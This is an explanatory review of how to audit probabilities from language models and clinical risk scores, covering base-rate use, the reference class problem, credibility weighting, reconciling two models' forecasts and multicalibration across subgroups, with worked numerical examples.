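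Both models came close to that answer, as people had. But in 99–100% of trials they said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models used the base rate. Claude's final answers also depended on the order of the questions, with all 210 at 100% when it estimated the shares first and a median of 95% when it estimated them last.

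The models also assessed a hypothetical person who had made the same judgment from base rates, and condemned that person's competence and morality more harshly than human participants had. If the same tendency affected a model's own answers on sensitive subjects, the model could have the right rate and still not apply it, though the surgery problem shows no sign of that.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far misleading features of a question shifted the judgments of three 2024 models. The average shifts ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, and prompts intended to reduce the bias slightly reduced accuracy. The figures combine base-rate problems with other errors, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, so the effect of base-rate neglect alone is unclear.

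In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested models on 31 real datasets from fields including medicine, finance and transport. The models ranked cases moderately well, with a median AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their calibration was poor, with a median expected calibration error of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama. On many datasets, the calibration curves showed probabilities that were too high or too low across the whole range.

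Giving the evidence too much weight would instead make the probabilities too extreme. A wrong base rate shifts everyone's odds by the same factor, and so does a correct one given too little weight. The curves suggest a problem with the base rate, but we can't tell from them whether the models lacked it or underused it. Lee and colleagues reported that MedJev ranked patients well but overstated their risk of death, which leaves the same question open. A general preference for one answer letter would also produce curves similar to those of Ren and colleagues, because they read the probabilities from answer tokens.

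An earlier experiment shows that a model can have more information about a rate than its token probabilities suggest. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on American census data, with questions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The token probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. They were too close to 50% in *base models*, which have not been trained to act as assistants, and too extreme in models that have. Calibration improved substantially when the researchers asked the assistant models for a numerical probability instead. Each model had the same information about incomes under both formats, so ignorance of the rate cannot explain the whole error.

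### Putting the rate in the prompt

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a base rate is to state one in the prompt, then change only that rate. The auditor needs to know how far the odds should move, but not the right probability for any case. Invented subjects make the test cleaner because the model has no rate of its own to use instead. For example, one item in *Latent Coherence* (2026) concerns the closure of a fictional textile plant and states that such claims are true 30% of the time.

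Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this directly on six small open-weight models, each in a base version and an assistant version. The models judged whether German texts had been written by a person or an AI, and the prompt said that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Moving from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so a model that gives a text a 20% chance of being AI-written under the first prompt should give it an 80% chance under the second.

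| Models | Factor by which the odds rose | A 20% answer would become |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of the rate | 16 | 80% |
| Six base models | 1.2 to 4.1 | 23% to 50% |
| Five of the six assistant models | 39 to about 56,000 | 91% to over 99.9% |

The base models underused the rate and most of the assistant models overused it. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, whose odds rose only 3.4 times. The assistant models also reacted more strongly to differences between the texts, so part of the overuse reflects a general tendency towards extreme token probabilities. When the prompt gave the human share first, the shift in Gemma 3 4B's log odds fell by almost half but was still twice the correct size. Most of the models were poor at the task, and some rated human texts as more likely than AI texts to be AI-written. The models might use a stated rate differently in a task they do well.

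Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, ran a related test on intensive-care records. They asked Qwen3-8B how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt included an earlier estimate of that risk, which they set at values from 10% to 90%. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. The rise was 24.5 points for a second outcome, the need for drugs to support blood pressure.

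Those shifts would have been far too small if the supplied figures had been base rates. Raising a base rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, whereas a shift from 37% to 63%, for example, multiplies them by about three. But the prompt presented the figure as the model's own earlier assessment of the same patient. Much of the evidence behind that assessment may already be in the record, and it would be an error to count it twice. Zeng and Zhang therefore think the figure influenced the model too much. How far a model should follow a number depends on where the number comes from, so an auditor who supplies a base rate should name its source and the group it describes.

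In the same experiments, the model gave more weight to bad news than to good. With the earlier estimate held fixed, strong signs of worsening breathing raised the stated risk by 45 points on average, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. For moderate and strong changes, the difference remained after Zeng and Zhang allowed for low estimates having more room to rise than to fall. This uneven weighting can lead a model to overstate risk even if it starts from the right rate.

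Telling a model to consider base rates without supplying one has had little effect. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions about future events. Brier scores were typically about 0.21. A prompt to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, which chance could explain. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030, a statistically significant difference, and moved forecasts further from 50%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

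### Looking up the rate or calling a calculator

A model can also get a rate or a risk from outside software. In *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) connected a chatbot to tested versions of medical formulas. It correctly answered 86.4% of calculation questions written in full sentences, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary language model. Calculation errors fell from 16.8% to zero. *RiskAgent* (2025) also reports that access to risk tools improved GPT-4o, though its accuracy on a standard set of medical calculations was still only 67.7%.

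These scores measure whether the model's answer matches the formula's, not whether patients had the outcome at the stated rate. The cases also tend to be tidier than real ones. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* notes that earlier studies used invented or concise cases instead of documents such as hospital discharge letters.

A model with access to tools may also rely on them too much. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models gave their own initial view between 20% and 65% of its full weight after seeing other evidence. Gemma-4-E4B gave its own view no weight when the evidence came from a software tool, but 60% when it came from a user. A model that behaves this way would readily accept a rate from a database, whether or not the rate was correct.

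The model also has to pick the right calculator, because one that works perfectly can still return the risk for a different kind of patient. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested nine models on choosing among 35 medical calculators. On a set of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly 66.0% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and o1 is now an old model. About half of the best models' errors were failures to understand the case.

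## Which reference class should supply the base rate?

Even when a model looks up a base rate correctly and uses it properly, somebody still has to decide which group's rate to use. Suppose a 55-year-old woman who smokes and swims every day wants to know her risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Her doctor finds these figures.

| Class | People | Events in ten years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
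| Women of 55 in the national registry | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| Those who smoke | 15,000 | 750 | 5% |
| Those who swim every day | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| Those at her doctor's practice | 50 | 4 | 8% |

She belongs to all four classes, and each rate is correct for its class. If a model puts her risk at 4%, that estimate is too high by one class's rate and too low by another's.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every individual thing or event has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes", so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In one of his examples, living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, belongs to both classes, so his estimated chance of benefiting from a move there depends on which one is used.

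The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the problem and proposed the best-known answer. *The Theory of Probability* (1949) recommends using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Under this rule, the doctor should prefer the rate for smokers to the rate for all women of 55. But swimmers are also a narrower class than all women, and neither class contains the other, so the rule doesn't settle which of the two to use. The rate for women who both smoke and swim could be above 5%, below 2% or anywhere between. Reichenbach accepted that no formula settles such cases and that the only remedy is to collect data on people who belong to both classes.

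In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have versions of the problem, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency. Under the classical interpretation, for example, someone counts equally likely possibilities but first has to decide what to count. In Dawid's example of two coins, the chance of two heads is one in three if the possibilities are no heads, one head and two heads, but one in four if the order of the coins matters, because there are then four possibilities.

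In the logical interpretation, a probability measures how far the evidence supports a conclusion, so it depends on which evidence one includes. In the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on how one describes the set-up. Subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief, but a doctor who wants well-founded beliefs must still choose which of the four rates to rely on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this objection to a proposal that doctors should treat medical probabilities as degrees of belief.

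### Narrow classes and broad ones

A narrow class usually resembles the person more closely, but it contains fewer cases. At the woman's practice, 4 events in 50 patients gives a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 19%. The national rate of 3% is based on 3,000 events, so chance hardly affects it, but it may not apply to this practice.

Suppose the true rate at the practice is 5%, so the national figure is wrong by 2 percentage points. A rate calculated from 50 of the practice's patients would be right on average, but its typical error would be about 3.1 points, so the national figure is the better estimate. The practice would need about 120 patients before its own rate became more accurate.

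The doctor does not have to choose one or the other. The credibility weighting that insurers use for death rates works for any narrow class inside a wider one:

estimate = Z × narrow rate + (1 − Z) × wider rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, and the constant k sets how many cases it takes to outweigh the wider rate. With 50 patients and k = 200, Z is 50/250 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 3% = 4%. This is the same as adding 200 imaginary patients with the national rate to the practice's records, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 events among 250 people. If the true rate is 5%, a blend like this is typically off by about 1.7 percentage points, less than either rate alone.

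With more patients, the practice's own rate counts for more. If 8% of 500 patients had an event, the estimate would be 6.6%, and with 5,000 patients it would be 7.8%.

The constant k depends on how much the true rate varies between practices. A value of 200 suits practices whose true rates average 3% with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 3 points, k would be about 31 and the estimate for the woman's practice would rise to 6%. An analyst can estimate the spread by taking the variance of the observed rates across many practices and subtracting the variance expected from chance.

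The formula assumes that nothing distinguishes this practice from the others. If it ran a clinic for families with inherited high cholesterol, its rate would probably be high, and pulling the estimate towards 3% would be a mistake.

### Place, period and recruitment

The wider rate also comes from particular people at a particular time, and they may differ from the people in the audit. QRISK3, the heart-risk score that British guidelines recommend, is a useful example because researchers have tested it on several populations. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built and tested it with records from general practices in England (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017).

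Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues then tested QRISK3 and a proposed successor, QR4, on 3.2 million people in England and 3.5 million in the rest of the United Kingdom (*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, 2024). The table shows the calibration slopes for women, where 1 is ideal.

| Nation | QRISK3 | QR4 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1.00 | 0.87 |
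| Scotland | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Northern Ireland | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| Wales | 2.07 | 1.35 |

Formulas built in England fit less well in Wales, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from place, because the records also differ. In England, Hippisley-Cox and colleagues counted events from general practice, hospital and death records. For the other three nations they had only general practice records, which miss some events, and they attribute QR4's poorer fit there to this gap.

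Even for England, neither score clearly fits better. QRISK3 has the better slope, but the paper's text describes QR4 as well calibrated and reports that QRISK3 overstated risk for the people it rated highest, which can happen even when the slope is good.

Rates also change over time. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* (van Staa, Gulliford and colleagues, 2014) studied 1.8 million people registered with English practices. After adjustment for age and sex, the rate of heart disease and stroke was 39% lower in 2010 than in 1998. A model that was exactly right for 2010 would therefore seem to understate risk by 39% if checked against the 1998 rate.

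Part of that fall may reflect changes in how practices coded these diseases, as van Staa and colleagues acknowledge. The rate recorded by general practitioners fell by 48% and deaths by 42%, but hospital admissions fell by only 6%. An auditor who sees a rate fall in one source should check whether it also fell in another before concluding that the risk has changed.

Recruitment matters too, because people who volunteer for research tend to be healthier than those who don't. The roughly half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69 who joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010 are healthier and less deprived than Britons in general. *External validation of the accuracy of cardiovascular risk prediction tools* (Hughes, Yiu and Zhao, 2025) applied four risk scores to these volunteers. The study focused mainly on psoriatic disease, but it also examined volunteers without an inflammatory condition and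 found that QRISK3 and the Framingham score generally overstated their risk.

The volunteers' good health probably explains part of this result, but the data differed in other ways. Hughes and colleagues counted only events in hospital and death records, whereas QRISK3's developers also used general practice records. QRISK3 takes into account whether a close relative had heart disease before 60, but UK Biobank recorded only whether relatives had heart disease at any age. Using that answer would make some volunteers' stated risks too high. The Reynolds Risk Score tended to understate risk in the same volunteers, so their health cannot be the only reason the scores fitted badly.

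### The Shonubi case and the choice of class in court

In December 1991, officers at New York's Kennedy airport arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian man who had swallowed balloons containing 427 grams of heroin. The court found that he had made seven earlier trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, but nobody knew how much he had carried on the earlier trips.

The trial judge first multiplied 427 grams by eight, but an appeals court rejected the calculation. The prosecution then produced figures for 117 other Nigerians whom officers had caught smuggling heroin at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. The judge concluded from these that Shonubi had carried between 1,000 and 3,000 grams in total. The appeals court rejected this estimate too, because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi, and he was ultimately sentenced for the 427 grams alone.

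The 117 smugglers were only one possible class. The prosecution could have used smugglers of every nationality, people who made repeated trips, or couriers at other airports. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors as a class presumably smuggle almost no heroin. Using nationality to define a class also raises a question of fairness. Even if the class was right, the data covered only smugglers whom officers had caught, and they may have carried more or less than those who got through.

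In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed treating the choice of reference class as *model selection*, the statistical task of deciding how much detail a model should include. A class that is too broad leaves out features that affect the rate, while one that is too narrow can make chance differences look real. Statisticians have criteria for balancing these errors. Cheng argued that a court doesn't need to find the best possible class, because it can compare the ones the two sides propose.

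A common criterion is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2m − 2 ln L

m is the number of rates the model estimates, and L is the probability it assigns to the recorded outcomes. The model with the lower AIC is preferred. For the woman of 55, suppose one side proposes a single national rate and the other proposes a separate rate for her practice. The separate rate improves the second term by about 3.0 but adds a penalty of 2, so its AIC is lower by about 1 and her estimate is 8%.

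The Bayesian information criterion, a well-known alternative to AIC, has a larger penalty for each extra rate. With 100,000 people the penalty is 11.5, so the single national rate scores better and her estimate is 3%. This is a serious objection to Cheng's proposal, because the parties can argue about the criterion instead of the class. Even if AIC is the better choice for prediction, a margin of 1 is too small to justify moving from 3% to 8%. Credibility weighting avoids such a jump. Comparing only the parties' proposals is another weakness, since both sides may propose a poor class.

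Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that the reference class problem rests on assumptions that nobody has to accept, including a "wholesale approach" to decision-making. This may be a good reason not to sentence someone based on other people's crimes, but it does not help an auditor, who has many predictions to check and needs rates for groups.

### When valid scores disagree about one person

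The facts used in a risk score implicitly define its reference class, so two scores can perform equally well across a population yet give very different probabilities for the same patient. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a comparison of two models of death in intensive care, covering 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by one percentage point. Yet the two predictions were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of patients, and 10 to 20 points apart for another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but only three appeared in both.

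Stern shows how this can happen with six imaginary patients, three of whom will have the event. A method puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two have the event, and three in a low-risk group, where one does. There are nine ways to do this, all with the same calibration and discrimination, and each patient is in the high-risk group in some of them and the low-risk group in others.

Stern concludes that people may have no single true risk, but the example can also be read more hopefully, as showing that a disagreement between two valid scores can be a sign that each has missed something. Suppose patients 4, 5 and 6 will have the event. One method puts patients 4, 5 and 1 in its high-risk group, and the other puts 4, 6 and 2 in its group. Patient 4, whom both methods rate as high-risk, has the event, and patient 3, whom both rate as low-risk, does not. Of the four patients on whom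 the methods differ, half have the event. If each imaginary patient stood for thousands of real ones, using both methods would give better predictions than using either alone.

Van Staa and colleagues tested agreement on a larger scale by comparing three published scores (QRISK2, Framingham and the Scottish ASSIGN) with a statistical model they had fitted to the same records. When QRISK2 put someone's ten-year risk below 15%, the other three methods all agreed in 89.8% of cases. When QRISK2 put the risk at 20% or more, then the threshold for statins, all three agreed in only 48.6% of cases and none agreed in 7.6%.

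Some of this disagreement arises because one score runs higher than the other. Average risk was 9.7% by Framingham and 7.8% by QRISK2, so the scores would often fall on opposite sides of a fixed threshold even if they ranked everybody identically. The researchers' own model is also an imperfect standard, because it estimated ten-year risks from people followed for only 3.3 years on average, with only about one in twenty followed for ten years or more. The agreement on low risks is less impressive than it looks, because most people are far below any threshold.

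Still, whether a patient near the threshold gets treated could depend on which score the doctor used. The choice between two chatbots would matter in the same way, and checking the calibration of each might not reveal it.

### Is there a right risk for one person?

Dawid considers whether a group's rate can ever be an individual's risk. He imagines that Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam, has failed 10% of his other exams, and that 40% of the other students fail this one. Both rates are relevant, since a good estimate of Karl's chance of failing should reflect both his ability and the difficulty of the exam.

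A group's rate is a reasonable estimate for one member if the estimator knows nothing that distinguishes that member from the rest. If the estimator knows nothing about the students, 40% is a fair estimate for Karl, even though the students differ in ability. It is no longer fair once the estimator learns that Karl is unusually bright.

Adding more detail to a reference class may not lead to the right figure. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An analyst could match him with people of the same age and sex, then with those who share his smoking, drinking and exercise habits. The rate may keep changing as the analyst adds details, and eventually Sam is the only person left in the class.

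Real advice often doesn't state which reference class was chosen. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid suggests that the figure came from a genetic-testing company's website, which gave people with a mutation in either of two genes a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70. If so, her doctors used the top of a range for a large group as her personal risk. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses the same case to argue that every probability depends on a simplified description of the situation and a method for turning that description into a number. Jolie's doctors described her as a woman with a particular mutation, and other doctors could have described her differently.

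Dawid then starts instead with a forecaster who gives every individual a probability, and asks what we can learn about those probabilities from the outcomes. Suppose two forecasters have the same information, and each is calibrated in every subset of cases that anyone could pick out using that information. Dawid shows that their probabilities must converge in the long run. So, in a sense, the information determines a correct set of probabilities. But changing the probabilities of any finite number of people wouldn't affect this long-run result, so the result can't determine Sam's probability. There is also no general method guaranteed to find the correct set.

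The "right" risk therefore depends on the information the forecaster has. This considerably narrows an auditor's choice of class, because the class should reflect the information available to the model. If a prompt gives only a man's age and sex, comparing the answer with the death rate of men with the same blood results as his would test the model on facts it never received.

### Making two models agree

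Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreement between models as a test. Suppose models A and B have each estimated the risk for 10,000 patients whose outcomes are known and who were not in either model's training data. The auditor selects the patients whose two estimates differ by more than a chosen threshold, say five percentage points, and groups them by which model gave the higher estimate.

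| Group | Patients | Model A's average | Model B's average | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher by more than 5 points | 1,200 | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| B higher by more than 5 points | 800 | 3% | 15% | 10% |

In each group the two models' averages must differ by more than five points, so at least one must be more than 2.5 points away from the observed rate. If the group is large enough, the auditor can measure the rate accurately enough to tell which.

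The procedure corrects the largest error, measured as the group's share of all patients times the square of the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed rate. Here that is model A's error in the first group, where that average is seven points too high. The auditor subtracts seven points from each of A's predicted risks in that group, raising any negative result to zero. This lowers A's Brier score by at least 0.12 × 0.07², or about 0.0006.

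The auditor then repeats the search and correction until the models differ on fewer than a chosen share of patients. The process has to end, because every correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount and a Brier score cannot go below zero. Both models may need corrections. In the second group, for example, A is seven points too low and B is five points too high.

Two people who accept the same data cannot keep holding equally good models whose predictions differ for a large share of the population, because the differences show where at least one model is wrong. Each correction makes a model more accurate, so neither person is simply compromising.

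It is less clear how much data this takes. Roth and colleagues prove the result for a number of records proportional to 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of people on whom the models may still disagree and ε is the gap that counts as disagreement. They call this a remarkably small amount, partly because it does not depend on how complicated the models are. But if the models must agree to within one percentage point for about 99% of people, the expression equals ten billion, more than the world's population, before including the constants in the full formula. This is a worst-case figure, and the procedure may work with far fewer records, but the proof gives no reason to assume that a few thousand are enough for such close agreement.

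Roth and colleagues emphasise that agreement on a probability does not make it true. Suppose it rains on about half of all days. Each day might have a 50% chance of rain, or something might have fixed the wet and dry days at random in advance. The rainfall records would look the same either way. Two forecasters who both say 50% agree, but a third with better information could prove them wrong.

Some disagreements will also remain. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey, who is among the 1% for whom two reconciled models still give different risks. The procedure does not settle his risk, but it ensures that few people are in his position. Because these cases are few, an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

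Both sides must also agree on which population the data come from, and this brings back part of the original problem. Two models that agree after correction on English patients could both be wrong in Wales. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) similarly separates the problem for a model that makes many predictions, which statistical tools can greatly reduce, from the problem for one individual, which they cannot solve.

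### Choosing a class for an audit

An auditor should fix the main reference class before seeing how the model performs against it, because choosing afterwards makes it possible to make many models look good or bad by picking a suitable class. The written plan should define the class, list the facts the model will receive and explain the choice. The best class is usually the one that matches the question in the prompt and the information supplied with it, provided it contains enough events. If it contains too few, the plan can specify credibility weighting and the value of k.

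One reference class is seldom enough, so the auditor should also name several reasonable alternatives in advance and report the result for each. Suppose the probabilities a model states for winning asylum in the United States average 15%. Comparing that average with rates from immigration courts leads to three different conclusions, depending on the reference class.

| Class | Rate | Observed-to-expected ratio | Verdict on the model |
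|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted or denied, fiscal year 2025 | 24.4% | 1.63 | Too low |
| All recorded outcomes, fiscal year 2025 | 9.9% | 0.66 | Too high |
| Applications granted or denied, June 2026 | 5.5% | 0.37 | Far too high |

The verdict on the model depends on what the applicant asked, so being right by just any standard in the table isn't enough to pass. If the applicant expected a judge's decision in June 2026, the last row is the best match, and 15% was nearly three times too high. To check the estimate for someone who had just applied, the auditor would need a recent rate that also covered abandoned and closed applications.

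Sometimes the choice of reference class doesn't change the conclusion. MedJev's average stated risk of death in hospital, 31%, would be too high even for the much sicker intensive-care patients in the records Jang and colleagues used.

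## Does agreement with the base rate hold within subgroups?

A model can match the base rate of a well-chosen reference class and still be wrong for everyone in it, because errors in one part of the class can cancel errors in another. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men a ten-year heart attack risk of either 10% or 30%.

| | People at 10% | Heart attacks | People at 30% | Heart attacks | O/E |
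|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 100 (20%) | 0.63 |
| Men | 500 | 75 (15%) | 500 | 200 (40%) | 1.38 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1.00 |

The model overstates every woman's risk and understates every man's, even though it looks perfectly calibrated for the whole population, with an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 1 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. If doctors treat people whose stated risk is above 12%, the 500 men at 10% go untreated, although 15% of them will have a heart attack. Ordinary recalibration can't fix this because it uses only the stated risk, so the women and men at 10% would get the same adjusted risk.

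### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard called *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a collection. With a tolerance of α, the people in a group who share a stated probability must have an average true probability within α of it. The model may miss this target for a fraction α of each group. The collection can contain a great many groups, and they may overlap. For example, it could include every group that four facts in a medical record can define, such as women over 60 who smoke and have diabetes.

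Checking calibration in many subgroups is useful because probabilities that are calibrated within one broad group can still discriminate against some of its members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender and a disadvantaged community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. If the lender gives every member the community's average probability of repayment, its probabilities are calibrated for the community but unfair to the members who would repay. If facts in their files identify those members, the lender must give them higher probabilities to be calibrated within that smaller group.

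The paper also gives a procedure for correcting a model. The procedure looks for a group and a score range in which the average stated probability differs from the observed rate, shifts those scores by the difference, and repeats. Suppose that half of each sex smokes among the 1,000 people at 10% in the table above, and that the collection contains four groups: women, men, smokers and non-smokers.

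| Step | Group and stated risk | Observed rate | New stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women at 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | Men at 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | Smokers at 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | Non-smokers at 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | Smokers at 15% | 18% | 18% |
| 6 | Non-smokers at 15% | 12% | 12% |

After step 2, only women have a stated risk of 5%, so the smokers with that stated risk are all women. The procedure therefore corrects the stated risks of women who smoke, even though that group is not in the collection.

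In a larger problem, a shift can open a new gap when the people it moves join others who already had that score, so the search has to go through all the groups again. The search always ends because every shift makes the predictions more accurate, which is also why Roth and colleagues' method of reconciling two models ends. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that making a model fair to subgroups in this way raises its squared error only slightly at worst, and that a large change in the predictions always lowers it. The six shifts in the example lower the Brier score by 0.0034.

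The difficulty is finding enough data. Each search depends on what earlier ones found, so a procedure that reuses the same records starts to correct for chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a technique from data privacy that reports a gap only when it is clear, and slightly blurs the answer. The number of records they need is proportional to log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 γ^1.5), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. If α and γ are both 5%, 1 / (α^5.5 γ^1.5) is more than a billion. This is again a worst-case figure, and far fewer records may be enough in practice.

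### Small groups and false alarms

Dividing patients by several characteristics at once quickly leaves few cases in each group. If 2.6% of 10,000 hospital patients die, there are 260 deaths. Splitting the patients by sex, five age bands and four ethnic groups makes 40 groups with an average of 6.5 deaths each. Splitting each group into five ranges of stated risk leaves an average of 1.3 deaths per range. To get 100 deaths in each of the 40 groups, the auditor would need about 154,000 patients, and more if some groups are small.

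Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is perfectly calibrated and the auditor tests 40 separate groups at the usual 5% level, the probability that at least one fails is 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a group then fails only if its z-score is beyond about ±3.2, instead of ±2.

That threshold rises slowly, to about 4.1 for 1,000 groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) proves a similar result, that the sampling error of the estimated worst-group error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. But the correction still makes errors in the stated risks hard to detect in a group with few cases. If the model predicts 6.5 deaths in a group, the corrected test needs 17 deaths to show that the stated risks are too low, and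 it can't show that they are too high even if nobody dies.

An auditor can also search for the worst group without listing groups in advance. In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a test that trains a second model on some of the records to predict where the audited model's stated risks are wrong. The test then checks on other records whether outcomes differ from the stated risks in the predicted direction, and compares the result with simulations in which the audited model is calibrated. Because the test uses separate records to find a problem and to confirm it, the search does not inflate the number of false alarms.

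In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the model that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Using 10,982 images, 261 of them melanomas, they found that the model overstated risk for some patients and understated it for others. Apart from the stated risk itself, age was the feature most closely tied to the errors. But they set the tolerance to zero, which meant testing for errors of any size, and with that many images the test could detect errors too small to affect treatment.

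The researchers also tested the model on 603 images from a New York cancer centre that recorded skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, from very pale to very dark. Only 22 images showed type IV skin, and three of those were melanomas. The model flagged all three at the chosen threshold, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. The researchers had too few images of types IV to VI for any statistical test to compare them reliably with paler skin.

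### Race and sex in heart-risk equations

The pooled cohort equations, the older American formulas for the risk of heart attack and stroke, had separate versions for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. The 2013 guideline that introduced them gives the example of a 55-year-old non-smoker with ordinary cholesterol and blood pressure and no diabetes. The ten-year risk is 2.1% for a White woman, 3.0% for a Black woman, 5.3% for a White man and 6.1% for a Black man.

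In 2015, DeFilippis and colleagues checked the equations on 4,227 people from a multi-ethnic American study. The predicted number of heart attacks and strokes was 86% too high for men and 67% too high for women (O/E 0.54 and 0.60). Both errors are overestimates, so they do not cancel when men and women are combined, but a single correction for everyone would leave men's risks slightly too high and women's slightly too low.

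Yadlowsky and colleagues found a more serious problem in 2018. For about a third of eligible Black adults, the equations gave a risk that was less than 70% or more than 250% of the risk they gave a White adult with otherwise identical measurements. Small samples probably contributed, since the developers had data on only 1,647 Black men, compared with 9,098 White men.

PREVENT, the newer set of equations, includes sex but leaves out race. Khan and colleagues, who developed it, reported median calibration slopes of 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men across their test datasets, both close to the ideal of 1. Many doctors welcomed the removal of race because race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. Leaving it out also ends the implausible gaps in predicted risk that Yadlowsky and colleagues found between people of different races with the same measurements.

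But leaving race out of a formula doesn't calibrate it for each race. Suppose the older figures of 2.1% and 3.0% were right for women like the one in the guideline's example, and one in eight of these women were Black. A formula without race would give all of them about 2.2%, which is right on average but about a quarter too low for the Black women. PREVENT can account for neighbourhood deprivation, which may explain part of any such difference. An auditor still needs to compare predictions with outcomes by race to see how much remains.

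### Group calibration in use

Meta has used multicalibration on a large scale. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which engineers specify only the features that matter, such as age and country, rather than a list of groups. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to say which groups they should protect. Decision trees use the features and the current prediction to find where the predictions are off and correct them. The method repeats this process until another round no longer helps on held-out data.

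In live tests of 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. On another platform, it improved ECE for 86.0% of 120 models and log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, for 88.7%. These measures cover all users together, so they don't show whether MCGrad helped any particular group.

The evidence on groups comes from 11 public datasets. Tax and colleagues scored each model on its worst group, using the strength of the statistical evidence that the model was miscalibrated for that group. Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated model averages about 1.6 on a single large group, and its worst score across many groups will usually be higher.

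| Correction | Fall in error, very many groups | Fall in error, a few chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The older procedure considerably helped the groups on its list but did almost nothing for the rest. So a hospital that corrects its model for sex and race should not assume the model is now fair to patients with disabilities. Tax and colleagues also warn that MCGrad may make predictions worse if the population later changes.

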